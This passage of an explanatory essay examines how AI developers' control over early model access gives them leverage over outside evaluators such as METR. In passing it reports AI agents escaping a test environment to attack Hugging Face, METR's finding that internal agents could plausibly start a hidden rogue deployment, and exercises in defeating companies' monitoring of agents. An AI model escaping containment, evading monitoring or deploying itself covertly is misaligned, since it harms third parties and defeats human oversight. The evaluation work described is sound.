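# Early model access and public recognition as leverage over AI evaluators

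## What do AI evaluators that charge nothing receive from developers?

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices. Developers are the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Evaluators look for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or designing biological weapons, and for signs that a model might act against the intentions of the people who run it. Developers cite the findings when they release a model. Governments, customers and insurers may rely on these findings because they cannot inspect the model themselves.

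Much of this testing is voluntary, and the developer decides whether an outside organisation may use a model before the public can (pre-release access), in what form, and for how long. An evaluator can therefore depend on the company it assesses for continued payment (fee dependence), continued permission to do the work (access dependence), or both. Refusing fees removes only fee dependence, and the evaluator may still receive much from developers in other forms.

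### The evaluators and their fees

Some evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models with publicly funded staff. Others are independent research organisations, most of them nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do without human help, Apollo Research is best known for its tests of deceptive behaviour, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Commercial firms also evaluate models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio.

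METR takes no fee for its assessments. Apollo Research has argued for payment: Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the case that evaluators should receive fair compensation, and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. What the other organisations charge is harder for an outsider to establish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers typically grant non-public access through bespoke contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. (The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have reason to know.)

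### METR's funding and conflict-of-interest policy

METR is the clearest case of an evaluator that declines payment. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation.

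Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, which is also an AI evaluator. A small part of METR's income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The promised money may be spread over several years, so the figure does not represent an annual budget.

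METR has tightened its rules on donors. In a fundraising post from about 2025, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier developer. Barnes also named free access to models as a source of conflicting incentives. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it still uses what it calls "significant free tokens".

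METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the blogger Gyges (2026), quotes a frank disclosure in which METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff.

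Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In September 2026 a widely read social media post alleged that some of METR's philanthropic funding traces back to a holder of Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation but said the outlet had not evaluated whether it was true. It also reported that the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders in question, denied that the shares had literally gone to his organisation. The claim remains unproven. METR has publicly disclosed what it receives directly from developers.

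### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, but can't see its internal workings. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all of the model's internal states and training signals.

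Depth is only one part of access, since even an evaluator with full access to a model would learn little about it in two days. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine depth with information and time in three proposed access levels (AL1 to AL3), which they match to the standards for "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
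|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Minimal: for example the developer's standing instructions to the model and assertions about its own test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial: adds the developer's test methods and details of the model's tools and settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
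| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive: adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Some evaluations have fallen short of even AL1. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week. That is usually enough time to find obvious problems, but not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one the public cannot download.

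### What developers provide, and what money could replace

Most of the other benefits depend on access to the unreleased model. Without it, an evaluator has to wait and test the commercial product. That product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, rate limits may allow too few trials for a statistically sound result, and any warning comes after the developer has decided to release the model.

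Evaluators can still do some work without a developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments dated between March 2023 and September 2026, of which METR labels 19 "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could evaluate without permission because anyone could download them. Evaluators can't download closed models, and some of those models are never sold. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could not have bought this access with any budget. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the AI agents these companies use internally could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without any human knowing, and that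 they plausibly had a motive to do so.

When a model declines a question about a dangerous pathogen, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training in refusal, and for permission to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. Developers do not ordinarily sell this access to customers, since doing so would defeat the purpose of the safeguards. After release, evaluators can still test how well the public product resists misuse, but those tests reveal little about what the underlying model could do if the safeguards failed. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic went further with the two government institutes, giving UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and documented weaknesses.

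Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" can help an evaluator tell whether a low score reflects a real limit, a refusal or some other kind of underperformance, and it may contain dangerous reasoning that the final answer leaves out. Customers of closed models often see only a summary of it, but anyone can read the full chain of thought of a downloadable model such as DeepSeek-R1. This is another reason why access dependence is mainly a problem with closed models.

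Free tokens are the benefit that money could most easily replace. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge customers by the number that a model reads and writes. METR has received tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several companies gave METR ongoing free access for research, even when it wasn't conducting a specific evaluation. METR could presumably use its donations to pay the public price for some of these tokens, but it doesn't give their value in its funding statement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $71 million that would take. It couldn't buy access to an unreleased model this way, because unreleased models have no public price.

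Evaluators also receive the time of a developer's employees, which is less visible. Employees have to set up the access, oversee the work and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues count this burden, along with the security risk, as one of the two main obstacles to wider access. Staff time can be indispensable when an evaluator investigates an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR afterwards argued that independent investigators of such events need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without the developer's cooperation, an investigator could approach former employees or send the company questions, but might not get an answer.

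An evaluator can check a developer's claims against internal documents, such as the company's own test results, descriptions of its training data and accounts of its safeguards. Even a short statement has some value, as when OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. After release, an evaluator without such documents has to work from the system card, which the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The developer decides what goes into the card, and a mention in it brings the evaluator some public standing.

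A system card is a poor substitute for access when the subject is the company's internal systems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company. In October it reported that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered weaknesses that testing the public product would not have revealed, because the monitoring is internal to the companies.

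The most recent benefits are hardware and office space, which Anthropic gave six METR employees in October 2026 along with internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR could buy laptops and rent desks itself, but Anthropic's laptops connect to its internal systems, and its office is probably valuable because of the people who work there. Evaluators who work inside a developer on such terms are known as embedded evaluators, and their contracts give them more freedom to publish than most evaluators have had.

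Evaluators that receive access also take on duties of confidentiality. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. Developers would probably share little with an organisation that lacked such rules. As a result, METR's staff know things about developers that they are not allowed to discuss in public, except through METR's official publications.

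### Money and permission

With enough money, METR could buy the tokens, laptops and desks itself. For a closed model, only the developer can provide the rest of what METR receives, and METR has historically had little assurance that developers would keep providing it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR described its evaluations with developers as informal pilots and said it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought evaluators should have.

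Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of company money largely meets the financial condition. The operational condition is much harder to meet, because METR cannot examine an unreleased Claude model unless Anthropic lets it. Gyges, writing a month before METR's staff received their Anthropic laptops, concluded that Anthropic could revoke, at its own discretion, any authority METR has over it. This fairly describes where the power lies, but it is not evidence that METR has ever softened a report to keep its access.

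## How can control over access change what an evaluator reports?

A developer can influence an evaluator's report without threatening anyone. Developers release new models every few months, and an evaluator normally needs fresh permission to test each one before launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that even after METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, the two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up. A developer that dislikes a report can decline the next assessment, allow fewer days for it or share less information, all without giving a reason. The evaluator's staff know this when they write, so they have an incentive to protect the relationship by softening the report, which means changing its scope, wording, timing or disclosure to make it milder than the evidence warrants.

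### Pressure without a threat

The incentive exists even if the developer doesn't want to punish criticism. An evaluator acts on its own estimate of the risk, and if it can't tell a tolerant developer from a vindictive one, it may be equally careful with both. An outsider may then find no email or contract clause as evidence of the pressure. In an interview for Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said of evaluators' privileged access that "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

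Academic research has a similar problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) draws on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that people who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. The paper examines twelve African AI evaluation projects. Teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. The study assessed what the teams were free to do and did not test whether dependence had changed any of their findings.

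In March 2024 the same worry arose over ordinary customer accounts, when more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to ban or sue people who test AI products in good faith. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported their complaint that fear of bans and lawsuits had a "chilling effect" on testing. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, the signatories also claimed that the risk of losing an account could deter researchers even without any legal threat, because they needed the account for other work. The signatories were describing their own field and did not measure the effect. Their point about other work also applies to METR's free tokens, since a dispute over one report could disrupt unrelated research.

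### Where softening can enter a report

An evaluator can soften a report before testing anything by choosing which questions to ask. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers largely control what gets assessed and who does the testing. An evaluator that wants an invitation may therefore propose questions that it expects the developer to accept. For example, it might offer to measure a model's hacking ability but not whether staff respond to alerts about the company's own AI agents. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) similarly argues that academics' reliance on companies for computing power shapes the questions they ask. This influence is hard to detect because outsiders don't see the proposals that an evaluator decided not to make.

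The scope of an evaluation can shrink even after the parties have agreed on a question. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing an unexpected finding if that would delay the planned assessment. An evaluator under time pressure might skip the test most likely to embarrass the developer and rationalize the omission as a lack of time. But a narrower scope does not necessarily mean that the evaluator went easier on the developer. SecureBio reduced its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model for lack of time and disclosed this publicly, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That disclosure at least lets readers see what kind of assurance is missing.

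An evaluator can also soften a report through its wording. Suppose a monitoring system missed a third of the attacks in a test. The report could state that number in its summary, or it could put the number in an appendix and write in the summary that the system "has room for improvement". Both versions would be accurate, but an official who reads only the summary would learn much less from the second.

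Comparisons between companies are especially awkward because any ranking puts someone last. An evaluator that has worked with four developers may be the only outside body able to say which has the weakest safeguards, but it has a relationship with each of them to protect. It also has a legitimate reason not to compare them, since the assessments may have differed too much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November 2026 and gave each of them different terms. If access differs this much within one company, a fair comparison across several companies will be difficult even for an evaluator willing to criticize them.

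Before publication, the developer usually sees the draft and may ask for redactions, the removal of material from the public version. Some redactions protect real secrets or stop attackers from learning about a weakness. But what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk, and a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this can lead to arguments. An evaluator softens its report when, to avoid an argument, it accepts a redaction it believes is unjustified. Good contract terms can make this easier to notice. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and allows Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

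An evaluator can also delay a report. It may have a good reason to wait until the developer has fixed a weakness, but a warning published two months after a launch can't affect the decision to launch. The most complete form of softening is not publishing at all. An evaluator might decide that a result is too preliminary to write up, or sign a contract that lets the developer withdraw before the findings come out. If the contract also keeps the engagement secret, the developer can withdraw without the public ever learning that there was an assessment. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that avoids this secrecy. It lets the developer block the findings but requires disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates.

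The public record can look too favourable even if evaluators never soften their findings. Developers who decide when assessments take place may invite evaluators mainly when they expect good results. Readers would then see a series of honest, reassuring reports and have no way to know how many assessments were never done.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation can show when softening would pay. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not estimate any real evaluator's position. Suppose that an evaluator has an unwelcome finding and must choose between a blunt report and a softened one. Five quantities matter:

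- Δp is the added chance of losing access if the report is blunt.
- V is the value of future access to the evaluator.
- B is the public value of the blunt finding, over and above what a softened report would provide.
- d is the chance that someone detects the softening.
- R is the loss of reputation that would follow.

Let p₁ be the chance of losing access after a blunt report and p₂ the chance after a softened one. The blunt report is then worth B + (1 − p₁)·V to the evaluator, and the softened report is worth (1 − p₂)·V − d·R. Subtracting one from the other, and writing Δp for p₁ − p₂, shows that the evaluator does better by softening if

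Δp·V > B + d·R

The left side is the expected loss of access that the evaluator avoids by softening its report. The right side is the public information lost through softening plus the expected damage to the evaluator's reputation.

| Case | Δp·V | B + d·R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values: V = 100, Δp = 0.10, B = 6, d = 0.2, R = 15 | 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Soften |
| Less risk of losing access: Δp = 0.02 | 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Report bluntly |
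| Softening easier to detect: d = 0.6 | 10 | 6 + 9 = 15 | Report bluntly |

With the other values fixed, the evaluator switches to reporting bluntly if Δp falls below 9% or d rises above about 27%. A promise of continued access would lower Δp, and a rule that evaluators must disclose redactions would raise d, without requiring the evaluator to become more courageous.

The seriousness of the finding also matters. If B were above 10, the evaluator would report bluntly even if nobody could detect softening. An evaluator would therefore probably report evidence of an imminent disaster bluntly, and the incentive to soften would be strongest for moderately bad findings, such as a safeguard that works less well than the developer claimed. Outsiders may care a lot about such findings when they accumulate over several launches.

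The chance of detection also varies within a single report. A journalist who obtains an early draft can compare its wording with the published version, but that comparison can't reveal a question the evaluator never asked. If d is zero for the choice of question, the right side falls to 6 and softening becomes more attractive. Rules that expose changes to the text could therefore lead evaluators to soften at earlier stages, where it is harder to detect.

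Real evaluators don't necessarily calculate this way. Some treat accurate reporting as a rule and would refuse to trade it for access, however much was offered. Others may soften without noticing, giving the developer the benefit of the doubt a little more often than they would give it to a stranger.

### Why good intentions may not help

The illustration suggests that an evaluator that cares about the public could be more exposed to this pressure than one that cares only about itself. Suppose a purely self-interested evaluator values future access at 20, for the jobs and prestige it brings, and places no value on informing the public (B = 0). With Δp at 0.10, d at 0.2 and R at 15, it compares 0.10 × 20 = 2 with 0.2 × 15 = 3 and reports bluntly, only to protect its reputation.

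Suppose the same evaluator also cares about the public. It values today's finding at 6 and the good it expects to do with future access at 80. V rises from 20 to 100, and the comparison becomes 10 for a mild report against 9 for a blunt one. The evaluator now softens its report, because its concern for the public added 8 to the case for a mild report and only 6 to the case for a blunt one. A large enough finding would reverse this result. The evaluator softens when it has one modest finding and believes that many important assessments lie ahead.

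The evaluator may also worry about other people's access. A company that gives outsiders access exposes itself to criticism that a more secretive competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues note that this could discourage developers from taking part at all. An evaluator might therefore soften its tone so that companies keep giving outsiders access. METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged this consideration in their own work.

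Evaluators sometimes soften their criticism for reasons unrelated to access. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, Beth Barnes of METR discussed an OpenAI system card that had rated the o1 model a medium danger in some respects without much explanation. She said she did not want to pick on the OpenAI team responsible or penalise a company for being more transparent. She was concerned that harsh treatment of candid companies would teach the others to stay quiet. She still called the episode a sign that evaluation frameworks were inadequate overall. An outsider who noticed only her gentle treatment of the team could easily mistake it for fear of losing access, so it is hard to prove from tone alone that an evaluator has softened criticism to keep access.

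The argument for softening a report now in order to do good later works only if the evaluator will report more bluntly next time, when it will presumably face the same choice for the same reasons. Suppose that V is 100 because the evaluator expects ten further assessments worth 10 each, and that 6 of each 10 comes from reporting an unwelcome finding bluntly. If the evaluator softens those reports too, each is worth only 4, and V is 40. The left side of the inequality then falls to 4, well below 9, and softening today no longer makes sense.

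### Access compared with fees

If a blunt report might lose the evaluator a paying client, V includes the expected income from that client as well as the value of access. Refusing fees therefore helps, but how much depends on how much of V remains. If fees made up 20 of the 100, an evaluator that gave them up would compare 8 with 9 and report bluntly. If they made up only 5, it would compare 9.5 with 9 and still soften its report.

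Anthropic's current arrangements show both kinds of dependence. The company will pay Accenture directly for its work and is discussing trial assessments with nonprofits that would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The nonprofits would have no fee to lose, but both they and Accenture need Anthropic's permission to work there. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers across the field control the terms of an evaluation whether they pay for it or merely agree to it.

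Dependence on access can be harder to manage than dependence on fees. An evaluator can disclose that one client provides, say, a third of its income, and readers can draw their own conclusions. METR has disclosed that its access encourages it to stay on cordial terms with developers, as NPR reported, but it can't put a comparable figure on that access. A regulator could cap the share of income that an evaluator receives from one company, but it is hard to see how it could limit how much the evaluator's usefulness depends on that company's goodwill.

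Access also costs the developer little money, though it takes staff time and carries some security risk. The developer can give either as a reason for withdrawing access. It could say that its engineers are too busy this month, which may be true, but the evaluator has no way to check. By contrast, a client that refuses to pay an agreed fee has broken a contract. Adan and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they classify resources. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, but they count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

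The most important difference is that an evaluator that loses a client can look for another client or a donor, while access to an unreleased closed model has no substitute. An evaluator that did without access would escape the pressure but produce a weaker evaluation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for self-driving cars. An analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless vehicles could compare their crash rate with that of human drivers because Waymo knew how far its vehicles had travelled, which public crash databases do not record. An outsider using only those databases would have been more independent of Waymo but would have had no reliable way to turn crash counts into rates.

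For some evaluators, depending on a developer for fees can be worse than depending on it for access. A small firm that loses its main client may have to dismiss staff within weeks, whereas an evaluator with secure donations can go a few months without access and spend the time testing models that anyone can download.

### The case that reputation protects evaluators

There are good reasons to doubt that developers often withhold access to get milder reports, although the argument so far assumes that they would prefer such reports and might do this. A developer invites outsiders in largely because other people will believe them. Charnock and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on access levels, argue that wider access can increase trust among governments, regulators and customers because it lets evaluators work more independently and in more depth. If those audiences came to see an evaluator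 as a mouthpiece, the developer would have used staff time and exposed its secrets for very little. Marc Warner, who runs Accenture's AI business Faculty, told Reuters that "Evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report". His company has an obvious interest both in saying this and in its being true.

A developer that understands this should tolerate a good deal of criticism, which would keep Δp low. It can even benefit from criticism if it responds well in public. The evaluator also has a lot to lose, because every developer values it for its credibility. If R were 40 instead of 15, the evaluator in the illustration would compare 10 with 14 and report bluntly, even with only a 20% chance of detection.

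Withdrawing access could also embarrass an AI company. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host embedded evaluators, and a company that expelled a well-known one after a critical report would draw journalists' attention to that report. It also could not easily find a replacement. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

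Finally, an evaluator that works with several developers has less to lose if one of them withdraws access. If the 100 in the illustration were spread equally across four companies, a blunt report about one of them would put only 25 at risk. The evaluator would then compare 2.5 with 9, which clearly favors publishing the blunt report.

Critics within the AI safety community find this far too generous. Some say evaluators are subordinate to the developers, depend on their goodwill, and are useful to them mainly for public relations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and "can almost dictate terms".

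The critics are right that each defence has a gap. The public can notice a withdrawal only if it knew about the relationship, and Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. A developer can also reduce access less visibly than by expelling an evaluator. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluation teams it announced in November, so it could turn away one troublesome researcher while keeping the organisation's name on its website. Working with several developers protects an evaluator less if the others also become wary after a harsh report. It may not remain possible either, because one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time.

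METR reported that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started a rogue deployment. No developer would have instructed it to report that, so "subordinate" is still too strong a word for an evaluator. Evaluators can refuse bad terms and publish the refusal, but they generally can't insist on an assessment that the developer doesn't want.

The two sides mostly disagree about quantities that nobody has measured. The critics in effect assume a high Δp and a low d, and the defenders assume the reverse. The defenders seem to me to have the better argument about flagrant cases, because suppressing a major finding would be hard to hide and ruinous if it came out.

 

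Their argument is weaker for choices that readers can't see. A developer benefits from a credible evaluator, but it benefits even more from one that is also slightly too lenient. An evaluator's reputation suffers for softening its findings only when someone finds out, and outsiders are unlikely to learn of questions the evaluator didn't ask or comparisons it left out.

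## Who gets early access, and when has it been withheld or cut short?

How much an evaluator risks by writing a blunt report depends partly on how developers have treated evaluators so far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says its members bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. The developers decide what those times and depths are, and their practice has changed considerably since 2023.

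### From the 2023 pilots to regular testing

METR first tested unreleased models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in early 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It published its account that March. The next assessment METR lists, of OpenAI's GPT-4o, came almost seventeen months later, in August 2024.

METR appears to have had no special access after the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety assumed during this gap that it routinely saw new models. Other evaluators also had little access. As of May 2024, the only recent publicly documented case of a developer giving a specialist evaluator a model before release was Google DeepMind giving UK AISI minimal access. Google had also let some outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and paid them for their time.

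Developers had no obligation to continue, and the work was a burden. Anthropic said its collaboration with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. There is no sign that developers stayed away because they disliked the 2023 results.

Access became more regular from August 2024. That month, OpenAI said it would give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. METR lists twelve assessments of particular models that it made in partnership with a developer, eleven of them from August 2024 or later.

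All twelve concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta appear in the list only as participants in the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and the list includes no assessment of an xAI model. A partnership doesn't guarantee a test before launch. METR published its work on GPT-4o about three months after OpenAI released the model.

### Testing time before a launch

Evaluators who do get early access often have little time. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of two Claude models released in 2025 had at most a week. By July 2026, some testers had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped the number of requests on that connection, so they soon ran out and couldn't run large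 evaluations before the launch.

Evaluators can run far fewer tests in a short window if they have to share a connection. Suppose a connection allows 1,000 test runs a day. An evaluator who has it alone for three weeks can make 21,000 runs. If five evaluators share it for four days, each can make 800. That may be enough to detect a common behaviour, but each evaluator would have about a 45% chance of missing one that appears once in a thousand runs.

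OpenAI, by contrast, said that it put GPT-5.6, a family of models released in 2026, through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" and worked closely with outside experts during a preview. The testers' complaints and OpenAI's account could both be accurate, because a developer can test a model itself for months and still give each outsider only a few days. Axios also didn't say which companies the testers were complaining about.

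Evaluators can get deep access even when they have little time. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model as well as a "railfree" version (presumably without some of the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

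Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that short access windows and limited connections are "downstream" of a more basic problem. Companies give access voluntarily, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side".

### Longer work inside the companies

Evaluators usually get more time when their work doesn't have to finish before a launch. METR had a four-week assessment window at all four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI, working under escort on devices that never left its premises. METR spent about eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown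 calls*.

| Assessment | Dates | Time | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (METR) | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Four weeks | Most capable internal models at four developers, with raw chains of thought | METR |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring (METR and Redwood Research) | July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Three weeks | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | CNA |
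| The Hugging Face attack (METR and Redwood Research) | Summer 2026 | Six days on site, over three visits | Internal records of the attack | Mother Jones |
| Anthropic's pace of research (METR) | Mid-August to late October 2026 | About eleven weeks | Internal data and staff interviews | Scripps News |
| Covert behaviour in OpenAI's models (Apollo Research) | Agreed in November 2026 | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | thezvi |
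| OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce) | Agreed in November 2026 | Six weeks | Selected models, test results and some researchers | thezvi |

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the shortest. OpenAI first allowed the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of it.

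Anthropic invited METR to examine the company's claim that its models had not yet doubled the speed of its research progress, and gave METR more information than it had expected. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR saw test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three that outperformed any publicly available model.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November are harder to judge, because OpenAI had promised more. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If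 an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also acknowledged that METR's first assessment, of a single large training run, would be narrower than the survey METR had proposed. OpenAI has so far given evaluators only part of what Altman promised, and, as thezvi points out, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

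### Government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI also rely largely on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes clear that its own arrangements with both are voluntary. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and CAISI tested it again after release. CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI publicised the discovery as a success of the partnership. A developer may not mind criticism that helps it fix a product.

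A government institute is probably in a stronger position than a nonprofit with the same kind of agreement. Governments buy AI services and can propose laws, so a developer would risk more by shutting out CAISI than by shutting out METR. But unless a law requires access, the developer can still decide which models the institute sees and how long before launch.

Some developers may release models without any outside test. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that the system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 model didn't mention pre-release safety testing. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and the omission doesn't show whether a government institute saw the model before release. Anyone could download and examine v3.2 after its release, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

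### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

A developer also exercises control by choosing its evaluators. On September 18, 2026, six days after its chief executive Dario Amodei promised to bring evaluators inside the company, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, which is part of Accenture, will lead the work, including testing models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area.

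Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reported. On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on evaluator independence. The letter said evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

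The researchers' objection would still apply even if someone else paid for the evaluation. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would remove the direct fee. But Accenture would still have the joint business to protect, and a harsh report could cost it sales unrelated to evaluation.

Anthropic may have had practical reasons for its choice. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026), and a large consultancy can probably supply more people at short notice. The deal isn't exclusive, since Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. None of this suggests that Anthropic expected Accenture to be lenient, but Anthropic gave the first place to an organisation with an unusually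 large commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

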